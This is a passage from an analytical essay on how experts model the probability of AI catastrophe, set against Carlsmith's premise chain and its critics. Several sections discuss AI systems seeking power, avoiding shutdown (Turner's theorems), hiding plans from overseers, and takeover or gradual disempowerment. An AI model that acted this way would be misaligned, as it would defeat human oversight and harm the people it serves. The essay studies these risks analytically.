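Soares also objected to how the model combines its steps. A *conjunctive* account of an outcome lists things that must all happen, while a *disjunctive* account lists things of which any one is enough. Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* conjunctive steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format.

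Carlsmith had tried stating his argument positively, as a list of reasons why humanity would be fine. Each reason denied one of his premises, and this version gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares replied that it was disjunctive, because any one of the reasons would be enough to avoid the catastrophe, so a reasonably uncertain person would end up near 63 in 64, or 98%. Carlsmith agreed that he had written the positive version mainly to deal with the effects of wording.

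What Soares wanted was a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. As an illustration, he suggested at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent about it. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. (These were not his own numbers.)

This part of the dispute is structural. An expert might answer 50% to each of four questions, with each answer conditional on the earlier ones. The risk would then be 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, if catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, but 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%, if survival requires four things to go right.

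Carlsmith objected that everything in Soares's example depends on whether survival really requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a not very competent research community might solve a fairly easy problem. If, to use an invented figure, there is a 20% chance of survival when at least one condition fails, the total is

22.5% + (77.5% × 20%) = 38%.

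A conjunctive list of requirements for survival therefore gives a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's chain gives a lower bound on catastrophe.

Carlsmith thought that some claims are more conjunctive than others. The prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires three unlikely events however it is worded. A modeller has to find the divisions that matter and, where one cause affects several steps, make that cause a premise. In Silver's case, the premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a sudden and concentrated jump in capabilities, or general incompetence in society's response. But he doubted that everything was linked in this way, because how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well people respond to it. Soares agreed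 that arguments differ in how conjunctive they are, but held that the argument for survival is one of the more conjunctive ones.

### A long list of things that must go right

Soares has since set out a rough model that puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive. He argues that humanity survives only if three broad conditions hold. The state of the world must allow a leading organisation enough time to build an aligned system and use it to prevent others from causing a disaster. Researchers must solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation must also be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under heavy social and time pressure, and must not leak the technology to less careful groups. He divides these conditions into more than a dozen smaller ones,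 and calls ruin disjunctive because failing at almost any of them could be enough to cause it.

Soares himself raises the objection that multiplying modest chances of success along such a list looks like the multiple-stage fallacy with the outcomes swapped. He answers that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He concludes that adding items can never push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If that chance were 10%, and a competent humanity were sure to succeed, the chance of survival would be at least 10% however long the list grew. His estimate therefore rests mostly on his low opinion of how institutions behave, and the pandemic response is again one of his main examples. He also concedes that some items can substitute for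 others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

Image generators show that a list of separate requirements can mislead. A sceptic could once have listed dozens of problems that a program must solve to turn a sentence into a realistic picture, such as anatomy, perspective and lighting, and multiplied the chances of solving each. But the problems were not independent, and developers did not have to solve them one by one. Pessimists can reasonably reply that the first image generators were bad and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm, whereas a serious failure by an extremely powerful AI system might leave nobody able to try again.

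Lists of routes to disaster have the same weakness as lists of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* starts from the observation that slightly low estimates for many required events make the total much too low. Slightly high estimates for many alternative events have the opposite effect. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%, but assigns each 5% because that seems a more natural answer. The correct total is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, but the estimate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A motivated pessimist can also raise the estimate by adding routes, as easily as a motivated sceptic can lower it by adding steps.

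Routes can also overlap. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 41%. If all five lead to catastrophe in the same 10% of futures, perhaps because they all depend on the same alignment failure, the total is only 10%. When steps or routes are positively correlated, an expert who ignores the correlation will tend to underestimate the total for a chain of steps and overestimate it for a list of routes.

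A single step can also contain disjunctive reasoning. MIRI's *The Basic Reasons I Expect AGI Ruin* (2023) argues that AI capable of doing science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If four such advantages were independent and each had a 50% chance of being sufficient, the step would have a probability of 93.75%. In a chain like Carlsmith's, an expert can account for this argument by giving one premise a high probability, without changing the model's structure. How high that probability should be still depends on whether the advantages are independent.

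### Survival stories

The four-safeguard model that Grossi examined starts from the ways humanity could survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) builds the model around a two-premise argument for catastrophe. The premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first is false if scientific barriers (a technical plateau) or a ban on research (a cultural plateau) keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and the second is false if alignment or oversight works.

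Catastrophe follows only if all four routes to survival fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each route, in the order above,

P(catastrophe) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

A 50% chance for each route, given that the earlier ones have failed, produces the 6.25% that Grossi started from. If each has only a 10% chance, each fails 90% of the time, and the risk is

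0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.61%.

Cappelen and colleagues also work through some less uniform views.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mainly trusts alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mainly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
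| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each route nine times the pessimist's chance of success. Because the probabilities of failure multiply, the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, but their estimates of the chance of survival differ only by a factor of about three.

The philosophers use the model to argue that the risk is hard to dismiss. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person must then put the chance that alignment or oversight works above 75%. By late 2026 a technical plateau has become difficult to defend, and an expert who drops it has three routes left for avoiding catastrophe. If each route has a 50% chance of working, the risk doubles to 12.5%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk rises to 72.9%.

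Although the model starts from survival, catastrophe is still the conjunctive outcome, as in Carlsmith's chain. It happens only if four things all go wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question will therefore get a low risk, and each route to survival added to the list will lower it further. Cappelen and colleagues observe that negating each premise of a similar argument for catastrophe also produces a survival story. Soares's complaint about which outcome is treated as a conjunction applies here too, even though the model's builders are trying to make the danger harder to ignore.

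### Who has to prove what

The survival model does change who has to give reasons. When a debate begins with a story of destruction, a sceptic can call the story speculative and stop there. Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on the sceptic, who must explain which route will save humanity and answer the objections to it. One objection to relying on a ban, for example, is that the whole world would have to agree to it, although each country and company gains by continuing to develop AI. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to their paper, describes the shift as asking decision-makers to start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then to consider how humanity might be saved.

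That starting point itself needs defending, and another critic argued that Cappelen and colleagues had not shown why extremely powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with humans. In their responses to critics, they doubted that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They also stressed that their model covers thousands of years, long enough for even nation-states to pose a serious risk of extinction.

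A claim of safety is harder to defend over a longer period. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4% by 2070 but 63% over a thousand years. To keep the total risk under 5% for two thousand years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 1 in 39,000. A sceptic who thinks humanity will be safe until 2070 doesn't have to defend such a demanding claim. People who share the philosophers' doubts about permanent oversight could still accept Carlsmith's 5%.

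The choice of default matters when a model is incomplete. Carlsmith's chain in effect counts every future it does not describe as one without a catastrophe, while the four-route model counts every future without a listed route to survival as a catastrophe. An expert who has never thought about the unlisted futures will not notice that the modeller has classified them for her. If the model were complete, the default should make no difference to an expert whose probabilities are consistent, because the chances of survival and catastrophe add up to 100% whichever one she estimates first.

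She could fill in both kinds of model, provided they use the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. The existing models cover different time spans and may also define catastrophe differently. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives, and Carlsmith might well count that as permanent disempowerment. If the definitions and deadlines match, and she gives 5% to a chain that leads to catastrophe and 40% to the failure of every listed route to survival, her probability of catastrophe must lie between 5% and 40%. The 35 points in between belong to futures that neither model describes, and she could not learn how many of those futures end badly by estimating the listed steps more carefully.

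## Objections from sceptics and from those who expect gradual harm

Pessimists complain that a chain of premises makes catastrophe look too unlikely. A sceptic can fill in the same chain and end up very close to zero. The philosopher David Thorstad did so when Open Philanthropy asked him to review Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's index of the reviewers' comments and probabilities, lists Thorstad's overall probability of catastrophe as 0.00002%, or one in five million.

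| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 |
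| Product | 5.1% | 0.00002% | about 230,000 |

The third and fifth premises alone separate the two by a factor of 32,000. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity would lose its power permanently. This looks like a parametric disagreement, since he answered every question, but his later work argues that the chain depends on a claim that Carlsmith never lists as a premise.

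### The unlisted claim about power

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals will all want it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
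- A wide range of agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and says that Carlsmith's argument needs it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, showing that power is useful to AI systems does not show that these systems would disempower humanity to get it.

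The usual informal argument is that AI systems will be misaligned and that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. He accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge would understand why hoarding keys misses the point.

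As an illustration, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a system would behave during a long task, when nobody has pointed out the moral question. Thorstad acknowledges that a system trying to disempower humanity would have reason to hide its plans, so a reassuring answer cannot rule out the case that worries Carlsmith.

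### What the theorems count

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad had already criticised this work in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his 2026 paper concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power it has in state *s* as

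Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the distant future. According to the theorem, if one state offers every future that another does, once some states have swapped labels, the first state gives the agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

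In a small invented example, an agent that cares only about long-run reward can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown and the room's three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, and in the other 18 the agent prefers the room. Turner and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense.

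Thorstad replies by changing the environment. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a sealed network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has six states and the room still has three, the same counting favours Dreamland in two-thirds of the assignments. Either most agents would go there, which gives designers an easy fix, or an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, in which case the number of states does not predict what it will do.

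He makes the same point about people. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values they assign to these outcomes would put a crime first, but it is not by luck that an ordinary person wants to help. To predict what a person or an AI system will do, we need to know how they came to have their values, and Turner's model does not include learning or training.

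Tarsney (2025) partly defends the theorists in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney formalises instrumental convergence using decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but adds that the idea may be of limited use for prediction. This supports the first claim on Thorstad's list much more than the last.

Carlsmith could also reply that his fourth premise needs only *some* deployed systems to seek power, whereas Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. If each of a thousand systems had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking power, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, many deployed systems are copies of one another, so their chances are not independent, and the systems that behave well might help to stop the one that does not. Even so, refuting Catastrophic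 Goal Pursuit would leave the fourth premise possible.

A low number in the existing chain can express this objection, because the missing claim is a step, and any expert who gives a probability for power-seeking has already taken a view on it. But the same claim supports both the third and the fourth premise, so a sceptic can easily count one doubt twice. Suppose she gives Catastrophic Goal Pursuit a 5% chance. If it is true she would put each of the two premises at 80%, and if it is false at 2%. The third premise should then get

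(5% × 80%) + (95% × 2%) = 5.9%.

If the third premise is true, the chance that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true rises to 68%, and the fourth premise should get 55%. The third and fourth premises together then come to 3.2%. If she had entered 5.9% for both, the product would have been 0.35%, about a ninth of what she believes. In his review, Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fourth 30%, which suggests that he avoided this mistake. His 2026 paper states the premises without their conditions, so multiplying probabilities for that version would be wrong.

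### An intelligence explosion

Thorstad's other main objection is to the *singularity hypothesis*, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Carlsmith's chain has no premise about this, but an expert who expects such rapid improvement will assume there is little time to fix dangerous systems or react to warnings, and will raise the third, fourth and fifth probabilities.

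Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified the growth they assume. In one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and then approaches infinity. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took so much extra labour and money that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Energy, capital and the laws of physics also limit growth. A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole would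 be only ten times faster.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure, since each equal gain in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

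Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply in *Rebooting the singularity* by distinguishing strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments in its favour and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model of research. When they presented the paper online, a reader objected to the assumption that doubling the computing power doubles the number of effective AI researchers, because copies of one system share its blind spots. The response used the example of a talented engineer called Ava. A laboratory that copies Ava gets less variety than one that hires more people, but each new hire is less talented than the last, and Ava's copies could retrain. The reader accepted that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number,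 but expected a company made up only of Avas to suffer from groupthink.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 makes such feedback harder to dismiss, but it does not establish what Thorstad disputes, that growth will keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude. A few years of unusually fast progress might still be enough to change an expert's answers in Carlsmith's chain. She can change them without adding a premise, but she has to revise each later step by hand, as with short timelines.

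### Capability without power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally with the chain. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough.

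They consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually describe it, and prefer to talk about two things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, and *power* is the ability to change its environment. Loss of control then takes two causal steps:

rising capability → growing power → loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence assume very capable systems will inevitably become powerful, and so try to keep that power from causing harm by aligning the systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that a company can audit a system, monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

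They also distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slow process by which organisations learn to use them. Electricity did little for productivity in the nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They cite self-driving cars as a case where the market rewarded caution, because Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence.

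Narayanan and Kapoor do not go through Carlsmith's premises, but their account suggests replacements for most of them.

| Carlsmith's premise | What their account would put there |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Capabilities keep rising, with no special threshold |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | Each sector adopts AI as fast as its rules and working habits allow |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | Operators fail to restrict what AI systems can do |
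| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | AI systems gain enough power to pose a catastrophic risk |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | Society is not resilient enough to contain the failure and recover |

Narayanan and Kapoor could write a low number on Carlsmith's form, but it would misrepresent their view. They doubt that developers can make a model safe by aligning it, so they might give the third premise a fairly high probability and look like pessimists. They are optimistic about restricting systems after deployment, which bears on the fourth and fifth premises but isn't named in either. A policymaker who saw only their answers might fund more alignment research, when Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient.

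The model can also get the effect of a policy backwards. In Carlsmith's chain, restricting AI development lowers the probability of the first premise, but the structure does not show that it could raise the probability of a later one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant for superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, they worry that one company could become so large that its accidents could bring down civilisation, so they favour decentralisation. An expert who shares this worry needs a model with links from restrictions to concentrated power and from concentrated power to catastrophe.

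Narayanan has kept to this position in talks. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, his answer to how prepared society is for catastrophic risks is "We have work to do but we're on track."

Critics dispute nearly every part of this view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence can be dismissed, and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies, because a technology could spread slowly at first and still end up unlike anything before it.

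Later events have weakened some of the essay's supporting claims more than its main argument. The essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress that forecasters inferred from work at Anthropic. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. This argument is weakest for AI companies themselves, because a company that uses its best system to write code and run experiments has deployed it in a consequential role without waiting for hospitals, banks or regulators to adopt anything. A central disagreement between the two camps is whether a system could gain dangerous amounts of power inside such a company before it had spread through the economy. None of Carlsmith's premises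 addresses that question separately.

The essay also makes predictions that, if wrong, could count against it long before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI outperformed them at both, it would be harder to argue that people can act as a check on AI systems.

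### Refusing to give a number

*AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. They had explained their objection to such numbers a year earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution provides little evidence about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate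 to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The remaining option is personal judgement, which others might still trust if the forecaster had a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record cannot help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by very little. Writing ε for the 1% floor, the better forecaster's average advantage under a logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε², while chance variation in the average score over N events is about √(0.1/N). For the advantage to stand out, N must be of the order of

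1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million events.

Under another common rule, the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes obscures the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and a tournament devoted to such events could drop the rest and still detect the exaggeration, though with difficulty. The objection about precedents would remain, since someone good at forecasting rare bank failures may have no special insight into AI.

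They also argue that a modeller's final number is always partly a guess. A careful forecaster allows for the possibility that the model is wrong, but cannot use the model to calculate how likely that is, or what the risk would be in that case. Carlsmith, for example, informally adds a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that those who call for restrictions must justify their probability estimates, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. They object to how such estimates are used in policy, not to probabilities for unique events in principle or to forecasting as an academic activity.

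A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Governments must also still decide which policies to adopt, even without an estimate. Suppose a policy would halve the chance of a catastrophe 1,000 times as costly as the policy itself. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the policy is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.2%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or has some reason not to compare expected costs. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because extreme stakes allow even tiny, poorly supported probabilities to determine policy. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The same reader asked whether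 governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

An expert with this objection can't express it by entering a low number on Carlsmith's form. If she entered zero, she would be claiming certainty, and even 50% would mean she thought the odds were even. A range would be more honest, but if she answered "somewhere between 10% and 90%" to all six questions, the product of her answers could be anything from 0.0001% to 53%. The modeller could let her leave a blank and record why. Dropping her from the results would make the experts look more confident as a group than they were.

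Another reader argued that forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike forecasts of asteroid impacts, have no baseline that leaves out human efforts to prevent harm, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a useful product. Two experts answering the same question may therefore assume very different amounts of safety work. Stating the assumed policies and level of safety work next to each question would remove some of that ambiguity.

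### Harm that accumulates

The critics so far mostly think Carlsmith's chain overstates the danger. Others think it focuses on the wrong kind of danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society's ability to cope until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. A healthier society might have survived the same shock.

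Narayanan and Kapoor classify some of these harms as "non-catastrophic but systemic" risks. On Kasirzadeh's account, calling them non-catastrophic assumes the point in dispute, because harms that are not catastrophic separately may be catastrophic together.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could permanently lose its influence without a final shock or any AI system plotting to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and some degree of public consent. If AI systems take over more of those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects also spread from one part of society to another. For example, companies that rely little on human labour can use their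 wealth to influence laws, and the new laws can make it easier to replace more people.

Someone who expects this outcome can be very worried and still get a low total from Carlsmith's form, as can the expert who fears a race between obedient AI systems. She could record how worried she is in a residual branch, but that would not show what drives the risk or what might reduce it.

She could ask the modeller to add the missing events as yes-or-no questions, but the order and spacing of events may matter as much as whether they happen. Take an invented society whose people start with 100 points of influence over their institutions. While they have more than 50 points, they recover 5 a year, up to the original 100. Below 50, they lose another 5 a year, because they no longer have enough influence to repair the damage. Three shocks, each costing 25 points, hit this society before 2070. If the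 shocks come ten years apart, influence falls to 75 each time and is back at 100 within five years. If they come in three successive years, it goes

100 → 75 → 80 → 55 → 60 → 35,

and then falls to zero over the next seven years. An expert who was asked whether each shock would happen by 2070 would answer yes three times in both cases.

She could still give a probability of collapse given all three shocks, since the chain rule always allows that. But to reach it she would have to imagine all the possible timings, work out what follows from each and average the results in her head, which is the work a model is supposed to do for her.

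Feedback causes a different difficulty. In a chain, influence runs one way, from earlier steps to later ones. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, economic change affects politics and political change affects the economy. Suppose that every point of influence people lose in the economy costs them *a* points in politics, and every point lost in politics costs them another *b* points in the economy. An initial economic loss of L points then grows to

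L × (1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = L / (1 − ab),

as long as ab is less than 1. With a and b both at 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points becomes 13.3. With both at 0.9, it becomes 52.6. If ab reaches 1, the losses keep growing until something outside the formula stops them. Two experts could therefore agree on the whole structure, differ moderately about the strength of two links, and disagree completely about whether humanity is in danger.

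A modeller can turn a feedback loop into a one-way graph by giving each condition a separate node for each year. This year's economy then affects next year's politics, which affects the economy the year after. With one yes-or-no condition each for the economy and politics, the years from 2027 to 2070 need 88 nodes. An expert could not realistically consider every combination of these, but she needs to give only eight probabilities if each condition depends only on the previous year's two conditions and the rule stays the same every year. She gives four for each condition, one for each possible combination of the previous year's conditions. But a fixed rule is a strong assumption when AI is changing quickly, and yes-or-no conditions are a crude way to describe a gradual decline.

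A more realistic dynamic model would track quantities, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxing human work, and give each a starting value. It would need estimates of how strongly each quantity affects the others, how long the effects take and how quickly institutions recover. It would also need a definition of the point of no return, since a slow decline has no obvious moment when the catastrophe occurs. Experts would disagree about many of these things, but some disagreements would be easier to settle than a dispute about extinction, because tax revenue and employment can be checked every year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of existential risk, think forecasts of economic and political effects could be useful.

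Sceptics would probably still object to how a model of gradual harm treats regulation. They argue that companies often race to the bottom on safety until governments force them to bear the costs, as happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken the public's hold on those governments. If the model treats regulation as independent of this feedback loop, regulation can correct a decline in human influence at any stage. If regulation is part of the loop, it weakens as the decline continues, and measures that work in 2030 may fail in 2050.

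## How a fixed structure shapes the answers

An expert who expects a danger that the model leaves out knows that something is missing. Other experts may fill in the same model without noticing the gap, and how the modeller divided up the problem can change the numbers they give. The method the organisers use to combine the answers can then change the result by more than most disagreements between experts do.

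### The car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. Their participants included college students and experienced garage mechanics, and the trees had four to eight main branches.

The mechanics considered why a car might fail to start. One group saw a tree with branches for the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems", with more detailed causes listed under them. They imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

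Removing a branch from a diagram does not change how many cars fail for that reason. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the first group assigned 40 of the 100 cars to the three branches that the second group never saw. The second group should then have put about 40 more cars under "all other problems". But both the mechanics and the students were largely insensitive to what the researchers had left out. Because the total had to be 100, they assigned the cars missing from "all other problems" to the causes they could see. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree presented it as two branches.

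"All other problems" is a residual branch, like the percentage point or two that Carlsmith added for scenarios outside his premises. The mechanics had seen many cars that would not start, but they still did not adjust enough for the omitted causes. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to expect AI experts to do better when they estimate what a model omits.

The effect on a chain of premises would be different, though. The mechanics had to divide up a fixed total, so they assigned the missing cases' share to the branches they saw. Experts filling in a chain have no fixed total to divide, so any probability they fail to put in the residual branch counts as a future without a catastrophe. The experiment applies more directly to surveys that ask experts how much of the risk comes from each cause. If such a survey lists loss of control and deliberate misuse but leaves out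 competition between obedient systems, experts will probably rate both listed causes as more important than they otherwise would.

### Splitting an event into parts

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation for results like these. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If someone is comparing hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

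P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. *Unpacking* a hypothesis means replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities. The list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so it usually has more support than the general description.

Suppose an expert's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2 and her support for "AI does not cause a catastrophe" is 8. She will judge the risk to be 2/10, or 20%. If the form instead describes the catastrophe as a takeover by AI, a war fought with AI or a gradual loss of human influence, the three might have support of 1.5, 1 and 1, raising her estimate to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the form breaks up only the alternative, into several ways humanity could survive with a total support of 12, her estimate falls to 2/14, or about 14%.

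The experiments in the paper confirmed both effects. They also showed that judged probabilities are *subadditive*: when people judge several parts of an event separately, their answers tend to add up to more than their probability for the whole event. But when there are only two hypotheses, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. An organiser who checked that an expert's probabilities of catastrophe and survival added up to 100% would therefore find nothing wrong, even if describing either outcome differently would have changed both probabilities.

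Among rival models of AI risk, one that divides catastrophe into separate routes to extinction should raise estimates of the risk, while one that lists ways humanity could survive should lower them. The multiple-stage fallacy is different because it concerns steps that must all happen, rather than alternatives.

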